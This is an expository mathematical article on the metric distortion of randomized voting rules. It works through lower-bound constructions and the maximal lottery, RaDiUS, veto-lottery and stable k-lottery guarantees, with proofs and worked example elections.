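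Let s(i, j) be the fraction of voters who prefer i to j, and ν(i) the fraction who rank i first. The average cost of i is 1 − ν(i), and electing j adds 2s(i, j). If a lottery elects each candidate j with probability p(j), its cost ratio in the simple metric for i is

$$1+\frac{2\sum_{j\ne i}s(i,j)\,p(j)}{1-\nu(i)}$$

Now suppose that 47.3 percent of voters rank the candidates a, c, b, 42.4 percent rank them b, c, a, and the remaining 10.3 percent rank them c, b, a. Candidates a and b each have a large group of supporters who rank the other last. Candidate c is a compromise that nobody ranks last, and it beats both a and b in pairwise majority votes. The table shows the cost ratios in the three simple metrics.

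| Best candidate | Ratio if a wins | Ratio if b wins | Ratio if c wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| b | 2.83 | 1 | 2.47 |
| c | 2.17 | 2.28 | 1 |

No lottery can keep all three expected ratios at or below 2:

1. If a is the best candidate, the lottery must elect a with probability at least 0.444.
2. If b is best, electing a that often already uses up most of the allowance, so the lottery can elect c with probability at most 0.128.
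3. That leaves a probability of at least 0.428 for b. If c is best, the expected ratio is then at least 2.07.

Electing a more often doesn't help, because raising a's probability lowers the limit on c by a larger amount. The best compromise elects a, b and c with probabilities of about 0.429, 0.407 and 0.164, which makes all three ratios 2.026.

We can also prove directly that no lottery can do better. Suppose the opponent draws the metric at random, making a, b or c the best candidate with probabilities 0.306, 0.323 and 0.371. Each candidate then has an average ratio of 2.026, so every lottery does too. Therefore, for any lottery, at least one of the three metrics gives a ratio of 2.026 or more.

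The bound depends on placing the best candidate's supporters at that candidate's location. Charikar and Ramakrishnan also considered milder metrics in which those supporters are one unit from the best candidate, like all other voters, and one or three units from the other candidates. If only these metrics are allowed, some lottery always achieves 2.

### From 2.026 to 2.1126

Adding more compromise candidates raises the bound. In the four-candidate version, every voter ranks a new candidate d next to c. Voters who rank c first put d second. Some of the other voters put d just above c and some put d just below c, so that 36.3 percent of all voters prefer c to d. With more than four candidates, a group of candidates replaces d, and its members appear in every possible order equally often.

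No voter ranks an added candidate first, yet each added candidate beats a, b and c in pairwise votes and ties with the others in the group. The group's members are symmetric in the ballots, but the opponent can make any one of them the best candidate. If the group is large, a lottery must give at least one member a very small probability of winning, whatever the group's total probability.

Charikar and Ramakrishnan chose the percentages numerically to make the bound as high as possible.

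| Candidates | Rank a first | Rank b first | Rank c first | Prefer c to a given added candidate | No lottery can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47.3% | 42.4% | 10.3% | – | 2.0261 |
| 4 | 46.0% | 40.7% | 13.3% | 36.3% | 2.0496 |
| 5 | 45.3% | 40.0% | 14.7% | 37.3% | 2.0632 |
| 10 | 44.0% | 39.3% | 16.7% | 38.7% | 2.0890 |
| 100 | 43.1% | 38.8% | 18.1% | 39.6% | 2.1104 |
| Limit | 43.0% | 38.8% | 18.2% | 39.7% | 2.1126 |

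With five candidates, this family already matches the bound from Pulyassary and Swamy's seven-candidate election.

To calculate these bounds, write M for the matrix with entries s(i, j) and zeros on the diagonal, **p** for the vector of the lottery's probabilities, **ν** for the vector of first-choice shares, and **1** for the vector of ones. A lottery with distortion D must satisfy one inequality for each simple metric:

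$$M\mathbf{p}\ \le\ \frac{D-1}{2}\,(\mathbf{1}-\boldsymbol{\nu})$$

Multiply these inequalities by the column sums of M⁻¹, which are nonnegative for the elections in the table, and add them up. The left side becomes the sum of the probabilities, which is 1, so

$$D\ \ge\ 1+\frac2\beta,\qquad \beta=\mathbf{1}^{\top}M^{-1}(\mathbf{1}-\boldsymbol{\nu})$$

In the limit, β is about 1.7975 and the bound is 2.1126. Numerical tests suggested that adding more adjustable percentages to the construction would not improve the bound.

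### Why the three-candidate case is settled

For three candidates, the bound of 2.0261 is also achievable. Charikar and Ramakrishnan prove this by reducing the biased metrics to six and then finding the worst election for them.

The metric computed for the library election shows how the reduction works. Its ρ values for a, b and c were 0, 4 and 6, and we can split ρ into two parts with values 0, 4, 4 and 0, 0, 2. For every voter, Lᵥ in the original metric is the sum of the Lᵥ in the two parts, and the same holds for Rᵥ. For example, voter 4 has R₄ = 6 in the original metric, and 4 and 2 in the parts. If both parts pass the test for some λ, the original metric passes too, because we can add their inequalities.

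With three candidates, every biased metric splits in this way. Apart from scale, the only possible parts are the three simple metrics and three others in which two candidates share a location and the third is 2 units away. A lottery's distortion is therefore the largest of six ratios. For the library lottery, they are:

| Best candidate or pair | a | b | c | a and b | a and c | b and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
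| Cost ratio | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1 | 1 | 1.53 |

This lottery's distortion on these ballots is therefore exactly 1.8. The three metrics in the earlier table showed only that it was at least 1.8. The simple metrics for a and b also show that no lottery can do better on this election.

We still need to find the worst three-candidate election. If the best lottery's ratio in one of the simple metrics is below its distortion, we can drop that metric's candidate and use the best lottery for the other two, which guarantees a distortion of at most 2. Otherwise all three simple metrics give the same ratio, 1 + 2/β, and we need to know how small β can be.

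The six possible rankings form three pairs of opposites, such as abc and cba. Suppose we move equal numbers of voters from the two rankings in one pair to the two rankings in another. This leaves every pairwise vote unchanged and changes β linearly, so moving voters in at least one direction does not raise β. We can continue in that direction until one of the rankings has no voters left. Repeating this leaves at most four rankings, in one of three patterns. Charikar and Ramakrishnan used calculus to minimize β for each pattern, and the smallest value, 1.9491, came from the election with the compromise candidate.

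The optimal distortion for three candidates is therefore about 2.0261. A rule can achieve it by solving a six-constraint linear program for the ballots it receives.

### Four or more candidates

With four candidates, the splitting argument fails. Suppose ρ is 0, 1, 2 and 3 for a, b, c and d, and a voter ranks them b, a, d, c. She prefers b to a and d to c, and in both pairs the difference in ρ is 1, so Rᵥ = 1. But if we split ρ into three steps of height 1, her preference for b over a contributes 1 in the first step and her preference for d over c contributes 1 in the third, for a total of 2. Her distance from the best candidate in the full metric is therefore only half the sum of her distances in the parts, so a lottery can pass the test for every part and still fail it for the full metric.

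Charikar and Ramakrishnan nevertheless conjecture that their bounds are optimal for every number of candidates. They support this by proving that, for every election, some lottery achieves 2.1397 against the simple metrics, so a different election could not raise the bound much with these metrics alone. They also conjecture that the best lottery against the simple metrics achieves their bounds for all metrics. Such a rule would require only the pairwise votes and the first-choice shares.

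Cai and colleagues are more doubtful that a natural rule would achieve the 2.1126 bound exactly, even if the bound is optimal, because they consider the election behind it so peculiar.

The lower bound has not improved since 2021, and Seddighin and Seddighin still listed 2.1126 as the best known in November 2026. MathWorld's *Metric Voting Distortion* describes the optimum as unknown whenever there are four or more candidates. For four candidates, it is between 2.0496 and 2.1248.

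## How does mixing two rules get below 3?

Until 2023, no randomized rule was known to guarantee less than 3 for elections of every size. Charikar and colleagues then lowered the bound to 2.753, and two independent papers reached 2.5 in August 2026. In all three papers, a coin toss, sometimes weighted, decides whether a maximal lottery or another rule picks the winner. Neither rule can guarantee less than 3 alone, but no metric is close to the worst case for both.

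### The maximal lottery

In the Condorcet game, two players each name a candidate, and the winner is the player whose candidate a random voter ranks higher. If both name the same candidate, each wins with probability 1/2. A player who names a Condorcet winner wins at least half the time, whatever the other player does. If there is no Condorcet winner, every candidate loses to some other candidate more than half the time, so a player may do better by drawing a candidate from a lottery.

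A maximal lottery wins the Condorcet game with probability at least 1/2 against every candidate. One always exists. Suppose one player must announce her lottery before the other chooses his. The second player can win half the time by copying her lottery. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, going first is no disadvantage in such a game if both players may use lotteries. So the first player also has a lottery that wins at least half the time, whatever the second player does.

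Write s(a, b) for the fraction of voters who prefer a to b, and set s(a, a) = 1/2. The probabilities p of a maximal lottery satisfy

$$\sum_b p(b)\,s(a,b)\ \le\ \tfrac12\qquad\text{for every candidate } a$$

Charikar and colleagues trace the rule to work by Germain Kreweras in 1965. Peter Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984, and several others rediscovered it later. Anshelevich and Postl's lottery for the median distance comes from a similar game, but in that game only the winner of each pairwise vote matters, while in this one the size of the majority matters too.

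In one possible cycle, 55 percent of voters prefer a to b, 60 percent prefer b to c, and 65 percent prefer c to a. This happens, for example, if 35 percent rank the candidates abc, 25 percent bca, 20 percent cab and 20 percent cba. Candidate a is 10 points ahead of b (55 to 45) and 30 points behind c. For a to break even against the lottery, we need 10p(b) = 30p(c), so b must be three times as likely as c. Candidate b is 10 points behind a and 20 ahead of c, so 10p(a) = 20p(c), and a must be twice as likely as c. The maximal lottery therefore elects a, b and c with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

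The six-metric test for three candidates gives this lottery a distortion of 2.39 on these ballots. The worst case is the simple metric in which c is the best candidate.

### Why its distortion is exactly 3

As before, let o be the best candidate and ρ(c) the distance from o to candidate c, and consider only biased metrics. Choose a radius x, and call a candidate near if ρ(c) ≤ x and far otherwise. Define two quantities:

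- r(x) is the fraction of voters who rank some candidate above another one that is closer to o by more than x.
- ℓ(x) is the probability that the winner is far and a random voter ranks every near candidate above the winner.

In a biased metric, r(x) is the fraction of voters for whom twice the distance to o exceeds x, and ℓ(x) is the probability that a random voter's extra distance to the winner exceeds x. Adding up over all radii gives, for average costs,

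$$2\,\text{cost}(o)=\int_0^\infty r(x)\,dx,\qquad \text{cost}(\text{lottery})-\text{cost}(o)=\int_0^\infty \ell(x)\,dx$$

If ℓ(x) ≤ λ·r(x) at every radius, the distortion is therefore at most 1 + 2λ. Charikar and colleagues proved this with λ = 1 for maximal lotteries. Let q be the probability that the winner is far. The main case is when q is strictly between 0 and 1:

1. Draw one candidate from the near part of the lottery and one from the far part. A random voter prefers each to the other with probability exactly 1/2. Otherwise, a player could beat the maximal lottery by drawing only from the stronger part.
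2. A voter who ranks every near candidate above a far winner also prefers the near draw to that winner. Hence ℓ(x) ≤ q/2.
3. Let u be the probability that a random voter prefers the far draw to o. Every such voter ranks a candidate above o that is more than x away from it, so r(x) ≥ u.
4. A voter who prefers the near draw to o must prefer the near draw to the far draw or the far draw to o. The probability that she prefers the near draw to o is therefore at most 1/2 + u.
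5. The whole lottery wins at least half the time against o, so

$$\tfrac12\ \le\ q\,u+(1-q)\big(\tfrac12+u\big)\ =\ u+\frac{1-q}{2}$$

which gives u ≥ q/2. Together, these steps show that ℓ(x) ≤ q/2 ≤ r(x), and the distortion is at most 3.

A near-tie shows that the bound is tight. If 50.1 percent of voters prefer b to a, the maximal lottery elects b with certainty. When those voters are halfway between the candidates and the rest are at a, the total distance to b is 2.99 times the total distance to a. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* had already proved that no rule that uses only pairwise votes can guarantee less than 3. Before the result on maximal lotteries, the best guarantee known for such rules was Munagala and Wang's 4.236.

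#### Which metrics come close

The proof also tells us when a maximal lottery does better. Since q is at most 1, ℓ(x) is never above 1/2, even at radii where r(x) is larger. Let H be the part of o's total cost that comes from the half of the voters nearest to o, as a fraction of that total. Replacing r(x) by 1/2 wherever it is larger removes exactly this part, so the lottery's cost ratio is at most

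$$1+2(1-H)=3-2H$$

The ratio can be close to 3 only if the nearest half of the voters are almost at o, as in the near-tie. If all voters are equally far from o, then H = 1/2 and the ratio is at most 2.

### A second rule for the bad cases

If nearly half of the voters are at o and 60 percent of all voters prefer candidate c to o, some of the voters at o must prefer c. They can do so only if c is also at o, so c must be as good as o. The second rule should therefore respect large majorities.

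Charikar and colleagues do this with Munagala and Wang's weighted uncovered set, which they describe in terms of covering. For a threshold β between 1/2 and 1 (called λ earlier), candidate a covers b if

- at least a fraction β of the voters prefers a to b, and
- whenever at least a fraction β prefers some third candidate c to a, at least a fraction β also prefers c to b.

The set contains every candidate whom no other candidate covers. If a covers b and b covers c, then a covers c, so a cycle of covering would make some candidate cover itself, which is impossible. The set is therefore never empty. For the same reason, each candidate outside the set is covered by at least one member of it.

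The new rule, RaDiUS (for "random dictatorship on the uncovered set"), draws a voter at random and elects her favourite member of the set. With β = 1, it is ordinary random dictatorship. The table shows how the result depends on β for the cycle with majorities of 55, 60 and 65 percent.

| Threshold β | Covering | Uncovered set | Probabilities of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.55 | none | a, b, c | 0.35, 0.25, 0.40 |
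| Above 0.55, up to 0.60 | b covers c | a, b | 0.55, 0.45, 0 |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.65 | c covers a | b, c | 0, 0.60, 0.40 |
| Above 0.65 | none | a, b, c | 0.35, 0.25, 0.40 |

#### How well RaDiUS does

Let R be twice the voters' average distance from o, and let δ(β)R be the smallest radius at which r(x) is below β. If at least a fraction β of the voters prefer some candidate k to o, at least one of them is within δ(β)R/2 of o, so ρ(k) ≤ δ(β)R.

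We write δ for δ(β), and b_v for the winner when the rule draws voter v. The bound comes from comparing b_v with two other candidates.

For the first comparison, note that o doesn't cover b_v. So there is a candidate k, either o itself or someone whom at least a fraction β prefers to o, such that fewer than a fraction β prefers k to b_v. The voters who prefer b_v to k pay at most ρ(k) ≤ δR extra when b_v wins instead of o. The others pay at most ρ(b_v) extra. The average extra cost is therefore at most

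$$(1-\beta)\,\delta R+\beta\,\rho(b_v)$$

The second comparison limits ρ(b_v). Let k* be o if o is in the uncovered set, and otherwise a member of the set that covers o. In both cases ρ(k*) ≤ δR. Every voter v likes b_v at least as much as k*, so twice her distance from o is at least ρ(b_v) − ρ(k*). At least a fraction β of the voters also likes k* at least as much as o, and for them twice the distance is at least ρ(b_v). Averaging over all voters, we find that the average of ρ(b_v) is at most (1 + (1 − β)δ)R. Inserting this into the first bound gives

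$$\text{extra cost}\ \le\ \big(\beta+(1-\beta^2)\,\delta(\beta)\big)\,R$$

In the near-tie, δ(β) is 0 for thresholds just above 1/2. The extra cost is then at most about R/2, which gives a distortion of about 2. The maximal lottery's ratio is close to 3.

#### Choosing the weights

The bound for the maximal lottery depends on the same function δ, because adding up δ(β) for β from 1/2 to 1 gives exactly H. Suppose the combined rule uses a maximal lottery with probability p, and otherwise draws β from a distribution on the interval from 1/2 to B with density w(β) and runs RaDiUS. Its extra cost, as a multiple of R, is at most

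$$p\Big(1-\int_{1/2}^{B}\delta(\beta)\,d\beta\Big)+(1-p)\int_{1/2}^{B} w(\beta)\big(\beta+(1-\beta^2)\,\delta(\beta)\big)\,d\beta$$

The opponent controls δ through the choice of metric. A larger δ(β) lowers the first term and raises the second. The two effects cancel at every threshold if

$$w(\beta)=\frac{p}{(1-p)(1-\beta^2)}$$

and then the opponent's choice of δ no longer affects the bound. The density must integrate to 1, which fixes p once we choose B. The best choice is B ≈ 0.876, for which p ≈ 0.552. The bound on the extra cost is then about 0.876R, and the distortion is at most 1 + 2 × 0.876 ≈ 2.753.

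Charikar and colleagues also give a simpler second rule, Random Consensus Builder. It draws a random voter and goes through her ranking from bottom to top, skipping any candidates that have been eliminated. When it reaches a candidate X, it eliminates every candidate Y she ranks above X for which at least a fraction β of all voters prefer X to Y. The last candidate it reaches wins. Mixing this rule with a maximal lottery guarantees a distortion of at most 2√2, or about 2.828.

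#### Why RaDiUS needs the maximal lottery

RaDiUS with a fixed β has distortion 1 + 2/β, which is above 3 for every β below 1. An example election for β = 0.6 has candidates o and k and a very large number of minor candidates. Forty percent of the voters rank o first, then the minor candidates in varying orders, and k last. The other 60 percent split their first-choice votes equally among the minor candidates, and all rank k second, o third and the other minor candidates below.

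Exactly 60 percent of voters prefer k to o, and k covers o. Almost everyone prefers o to any given minor candidate, but o doesn't cover the minor candidates, because slightly fewer than 60 percent prefer k to each of them. The rule therefore excludes o and elects a minor candidate. If the 40 percent who prefer o to k are located at o and the other voters are one unit away from it, the voters' total distance to the minor candidate can be 4.33 times their total distance to o. The maximal lottery elects k, since k wins every pairwise vote, and the total distance to k in the same metric is only 2.33 times the total distance to o.

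### The veto lottery

According to Cai and colleagues, the bound of 2.753 stood for more than three years. Frank and Ye then independently found the same replacement for RaDiUS within days of each other, and they present it in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (2026). Frank reports that the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol suggested the combination after a long discussion of another approach.

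Ye explains why a veto rule works well with a maximal lottery. The maximal lottery's limit of ℓ(x) ≤ 1/2 helps only when r(x) is above 1/2, so the second rule must do well when r(x) is small. When r(x) is small, most voters roughly agree on which candidates are close to o and which are far. They rank the far ones near the bottom, and their vetoes reinforce one another.

The starting point is a continuous version of Plurality Veto from *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion*. The voters no longer take turns but all act at once:

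1. At time 0, each candidate's score is the fraction of voters who rank that candidate first.
2. At every moment, each voter lowers the score of the candidate she likes least among those whose score is still positive. A candidate's score falls at a rate equal to the fraction of voters acting against that candidate.
3. The total score falls from 1 to 0 between time 0 and time 1.

Electing a candidate whose score lasts until time 1 guarantees a distortion of 3. Ye's veto lottery, which Frank calls Integrated Veto, instead uses the scores from the entire process. It elects candidate j with probability

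$$p(j)=2\int_0^1 z_j(t)\,dt$$

where z_j(t) is j's score at time t. The factor 2 makes the probabilities add up to 1, since the total score at time t is 1 − t and its average is 1/2. A candidate whom nobody ranks first never has a positive score and cannot win.

#### The library election again

Voters 1 and 2 rank the sites abc, voter 3 ranks them bac, voter 4 bca and voter 5 cba. At first, voters 1, 2 and 3 act against c, and voters 4 and 5 act against a. Site c's score starts at 0.2 and falls at a rate of 0.6, so it reaches 0 at time 1/3. Voter 3 then acts against a, and voters 1 and 2 act against b. Site a's score reaches 0 at time 7/9, after which everyone acts against b.

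| Time | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 1/3 | 0.267 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 7/9 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scores fall at a constant rate between these times, so each phase's contribution to a site's probability is its length times the sum of the site's scores at the start and end of the phase. For site a, this gives 1/3 × (0.400 + 0.267) + 4/9 × 0.267 = 0.341. Site b's probability is 0.593 and site c's is 0.067.

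The combined rule uses a fair coin toss to choose between the veto lottery and a maximal lottery. Since b is the Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always elects b. The combined rule therefore elects a, b and c with probabilities 0.170, 0.796 and 0.033.

### The proof of 2.5

Fix a radius x, and define near and far as before. Let F(t) be the total score of the far candidates at time t, so F(0) is the fraction of voters whose first choice is far.

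1. Suppose a far candidate j still has a positive score at time t, and a voter ranks every near candidate above j. Then the candidate she acts against is also far, because she likes j less than every near candidate.
2. Hence the fraction of voters who rank every near candidate above j is at most the rate at which the far candidates lose score, −F′(t).
3. By definition, ℓ(x) for the veto lottery is the sum of p(j) times that fraction over all far candidates j. Replacing p(j) by its formula gives

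$$\ell(x)\ \le\ 2\int_0^1 \big(-F'(t)\big)F(t)\,dt\ =\ F(0)^2$$

4. A voter whose first choice is far ranks that candidate above o, so r(x) counts her. Therefore F(0) ≤ r(x), and ℓ(x) ≤ r(x)².
5. For a maximal lottery, ℓ(x) is at most the smaller of r(x) and 1/2. Writing r for r(x), the fair mixture satisfies

$$\ell(x)\ \le\ \tfrac12\Big(r^2+\min\big\{r,\tfrac12\big\}\Big)\ \le\ \tfrac34\,r$$

If r ≤ 1/2, the last step holds because r² ≤ r/2. If r ≥ 1/2, it is equivalent to (2r − 1)(r − 1) ≤ 0, which is true for r between 1/2 and 1. So λ = 3/4, and the distortion is at most 1 + 2 × 3/4 = 2.5.

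In the third step, an early veto against far candidates counts for more than a late one, because the far candidates' total score is higher early on. Averaging over time produces the square.

In some metrics, including the simple metrics, r(x) has the same value at every radius where it is positive. For these metrics, the proof gives the following bounds on the cost ratio.

| Value of r(x) | Maximal lottery | Veto lottery | Even mixture |
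|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.33 | 2.5 | 2.42 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

For the ratio to approach 3 at the radii that contribute most of the cost, r(x) must be at most about 1/2 under a maximal lottery and close to 1 under the veto lottery. No metric meets both conditions, so choosing between the two rules at random helps for the same reason that a coin flip helps in the tied election.

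A maximal lottery uses only the pairwise votes, and the veto lottery elects only candidates whom somebody ranks first. A rule with either restriction cannot guarantee a distortion below 3. Cai and colleagues note that every earlier rule with a distortion below 3 mixes an exact or approximate maximal lottery with another rule.

#### The cost of insurance

A rule can have a better guarantee over all elections without doing better in each one. The table shows each rule's distortion, calculated with the six-metric test, on the library ballots and on the ballots with the 55, 60 and 65 percent majorities.

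| Rule | Library | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 2.33 | 2.39 |
| Maximal lottery with RaDiUS | 2.16 | 2.27 |
| Maximal lottery with veto lottery | 2.13 | 2.18 |
| Veto lottery | 1.92 | 2.03 |

On both sets of ballots, adding a maximal lottery to the veto lottery raises the distortion. The maximal lottery is worth including for elections in which a compromise candidate is nobody's first choice.

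#### Why different weights cannot help

Ye constructed such an election to show that 2.5 is the limit for this pair of rules. Its candidates are o, a compromise candidate m, and two large groups of minor candidates, X and Y. Every voter ranks a minor candidate first, and the candidates within each group have equally many supporters.

- Slightly more than half of the voters have a favourite in X. They rank m second and o third, followed by the rest of X and then all of Y.
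- The others have a favourite in Y. They rank o second, followed by the rest of Y, then m, and finally all of X.

Candidate m wins every pairwise vote, so the maximal lottery elects m. The veto lottery can elect only minor candidates, and it gives each group a probability of about one half.

In the first metric, o and all of Y are at one point, together with the voters whose favourites are in Y. Candidate m and all of X are at a second point, and the remaining voters are halfway between. In the second metric, every voter is one unit from o and from the candidates she ranks above o, and three units from the candidates she ranks below it. As the groups grow and the two halves of the electorate become nearly equal, the cost ratios approach these values:

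| | Maximal lottery | Veto lottery | Veto lottery with probability λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First metric | 3 | 2 | 3 − λ |
| Second metric | 2 | 3 | 2 + λ |

The larger of the two ratios in the last column is smallest at λ = 1/2, where both are 2.5. Both metrics fit the same ballots, so adjusting λ to the ballots, a possibility that Frank had left open, doesn't help. Changing how much each moment of the veto process counts doesn't help either, because at every moment the candidates in X hold at least half of the remaining score, and m and o hold none. Any weighted average of the scores is therefore at least as bad in both metrics. Frank's other suggestion, to mix more than two rules, remains possible.

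## How does a single lottery come close to the lower bound?

The even mixture of a maximal lottery and the veto lottery guarantees 2.5, and changing the weights doesn't help. The best known guarantee, 2.1248, comes from a single lottery that solves a modified Condorcet game, in which one candidate has to beat several draws from the lottery at once.

### One candidate against k draws

In the original game, each player names one candidate. In the generalized game, one player, the defender, chooses a lottery and draws k candidates from it independently. The other player, the attacker, names a single candidate and wins only if a random voter prefers it to all k draws. A stable k-lottery minimizes the attacker's best chance of winning. With k = 1, it is a maximal lottery. As k grows, the attacker can win only with voters who rank the named candidate at or near the top, and the stable k-lottery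 approaches random dictatorship.

Cai and colleagues trace the idea to a 2020 paper by Cheng, Jiang, Munagala and Wang on choosing committees. Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Tan and Wang introduced the version with independent draws in 2025.

Under a stable k-lottery, no attacker wins with probability above 1/(k + 1). The proof extends the copying argument for maximal lotteries. If the defender copies the attacker's lottery, the attacker's candidate and the defender's k candidates are k + 1 independent draws from the same lottery. If we break ties between copies of one candidate at random, each draw is the voter's favourite with probability 1/(k + 1). By the minimax theorem, the defender does just as well when she announces her lottery first.

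With two candidates, we can work out these lotteries by hand. If a fraction x of the voters prefers b, the stable 2-lottery elects b with probability 3x − 1 when x is between 1/3 and 2/3, and always elects the leader outside that range. The table shows the results for a 60/40 split.

| Rule | Probability of electing b | Distortion on these ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery (k = 1) | 1 | 2.33 |
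| Stable 2-lottery | 0.80 | 2.07 |
| Stable 3-lottery | 0.68 | 1.97 |
| Random dictatorship (k → ∞) | 0.60 | 2.20 |
| Best possible lottery | 0.69 | 1.92 |

A maximal lottery reacts too strongly to small majorities, and random dictatorship reacts too weakly to large ones. Stable k-lotteries lie between the two, and they also have low distortion with three candidates. In the library election, the stable 2-lottery elects a with probability 0.2 and b with probability 0.8, for a distortion of 2.07. In the cycle with majorities of 55, 60 and 65 percent, it elects a, b and c with probabilities of about 0.24, 0.38 and 0.38, for a distortion of 2.06. The even mixture from the previous section has higher distortions on these ballots, 2.13 and 2.18.

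### The favourite of k + 1 draws

The distortion proofs depend on another property of stable k-lotteries, called stationarity. If we draw k + 1 candidates from the lottery and elect a random voter's favourite among them, each candidate wins with the same probability as in a single draw.

The proof is short. Let p(c) be the probability of candidate c in the lottery. Any of the k + 1 draws could be the voter's favourite, so c wins this experiment with probability

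$$(k+1)\cdot p(c)\cdot \Pr[\,c \text{ beats } k \text{ draws}\,]\ \le\ (k+1)\cdot p(c)\cdot\frac{1}{k+1}\ =\ p(c)$$

No candidate's probability rises. The probabilities add up to 1 before and after, so none can fall either.

We can check this for the 60/40 split with k = 2. If we draw three candidates, a voter who prefers b elects b unless all three draws are a, and a voter who prefers a elects b only if all three are b. Candidate b wins with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.2³) + 0.4 × 0.8³ = 0.8, as in the original lottery.

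A voter usually likes her favourite of k + 1 drawn candidates better than a single draw. But different voters favour different candidates, and stationarity means that their choices balance out, leaving each candidate's overall probability unchanged.

### Bounding the distortion voter by voter

Cai and colleagues prove that a stable k-lottery has distortion at most 1 + 2λₖ, where

$$\lambda_k=\frac{1+(k-1)(k+1)^{-1/(k-1)}}{k}\quad (k\ge 2),\qquad \lambda_1=1$$

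They also prove that this bound is exact for every k.

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 3 | 2.333 | 2.333 | 2.377 | 2.422 | 2.579 | 2.910 |

So two or three draws are best, and both give 7/3.

As before, let o be the best candidate, ρ(c) the distance from o to c, Lᵥ voter v's expected extra distance in the biased metric, and Rᵥ twice her distance from o. We need to show that the average of Lᵥ is at most λₖ times the average of Rᵥ. We can't do this by proving Lᵥ ≤ λₖRᵥ for each voter separately, because a voter located at o has Rᵥ = 0 but a positive Lᵥ if the lottery can elect a distant candidate.

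The proof therefore adds a correction that is negative for such voters and averages to zero over the electorate. Stationarity supplies one. Let b be a single draw from the lottery, and let b̂ be v's favourite of k + 1 draws. For any function Φ, the difference

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(\rho(\hat b))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(\rho(b))\big]$$

averages to zero over voters, because b̂ then has the same distribution as b. A voter at o prefers candidates near o, so her favourite of several draws tends to be closer to o than a single draw. If Φ is increasing, her correction is negative.

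It remains to choose Φ, which may depend on the lottery and on ρ but not on the voter, so that

$$L_v+\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(\rho(\hat b))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(\rho(b))\big]\ \le\ \lambda_k R_v$$

holds for every voter. Averaging this over the electorate removes the correction and leaves the bound we want.

Picture the voter's ranking as a line from 0 to 1 with her least favourite candidate on the left, where each candidate occupies an interval as long as its probability in the lottery. A random draw is then a uniformly random point on this line, and her favourite of several draws is the rightmost point. Let ρᵥ(s) be the distance from o to the candidate at point s. Let hᵥ(s) be the amount by which ρᵥ(s) exceeds the smallest distance from o among that candidate and all those she ranks lower. By the biased-metric formulas, hᵥ(s) is between 0 and Rᵥ, and

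$$L_v=\mathbb{E}[\rho(b)]-\int_0^1 h_v(s)\,ds$$

The rest of the proof compares both b and b̂ with whichever of the k + 1 draws is closest to o.

1. Let F(t) be the probability that a single draw is within distance t of o. A single draw is farther than t with probability 1 − F(t), and the closest of k + 1 draws is farther than t with probability (1 − F(t))ᵏ⁺¹. Choose Φ so that its slope at t is 1/(1 − (1 − F(t))ᵏ). The expected value of Φ is then larger for a single draw than for the closest draw by

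$$\int_0^\infty \frac{(1-F)-(1-F)^{k+1}}{1-(1-F)^k}\,dt=\int_0^\infty (1-F)\,dt=\mathbb{E}[\rho(b)]$$

   This cancels the term E[ρ(b)] in the formula for Lᵥ.

2. Now compare the voter's favourite with the closest draw. The rightmost of k + 1 random points has density (k + 1)sᵏ at s, and the other k points are uniform on the interval from 0 to s. The two draws differ only if one of those k points belongs to a candidate closer to o. For any t, the candidates within distance t of o make up at least s times as large a share of the whole line as of the interval from 0 to s. With the chosen slope, it follows that the expected difference in Φ, given s, is at most hᵥ(s)/s. Averaging over s gives at most

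$$\int_0^1 (k+1)\,s^{k-1}\,h_v(s)\,ds$$

3. Putting these together, the left side of the inequality for voter v is at most

$$\int_0^1\big((k+1)s^{k-1}-1\big)\,h_v(s)\,ds\ \le\ R_v\int_0^1\max\big\{(k+1)s^{k-1}-1,\ 0\big\}\,ds\ =\ \lambda_kR_v$$

For k = 2, the last integrand is 3s − 1 from s = 1/3 onwards, and its integral is 2/3.

If the lottery cannot elect o or any candidate at the same place, the slope of Φ is infinite near zero. Cai and colleagues therefore give o a tiny probability and let it shrink to zero. One extra term remains, and it has the right sign because o beats k draws with probability at most 1/(k + 1).

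### An election that reaches 7/3

An example with twelve voters and four candidates shows that the bound for k = 2 is exact. The candidates are the best candidate o and three interchangeable candidates x, y and z. Three voters rank o first, and each ranks the others in a different one of the orders xyz, yzx and zxy. The other nine voters rank o third, and three of them use each of these orders for x, y and z.

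The stable 2-lottery draws x, y or z with equal probability and never elects o. A quarter of the voters always prefer o to both draws. The other three quarters do so only if both draws are the candidate they rank last, which happens with probability 1/9. A randomly chosen voter therefore prefers o to both draws with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3, which is the limit for k = 2.

In the worst metric, the voters who rank o first are at o, two units from each of the other candidates. The other voters are one unit from o and from each of the two candidates they prefer to o, and three units from the candidate they rank last.

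| Voters | Distance to o | Expected distance to the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 who rank o first | 0 | 2 |
| 9 who rank o third | 1 | 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 5/3 |
| Total | 9 | 3 × 2 + 9 × 5/3 = 21 |

The ratio is 21/9 = 7/3.

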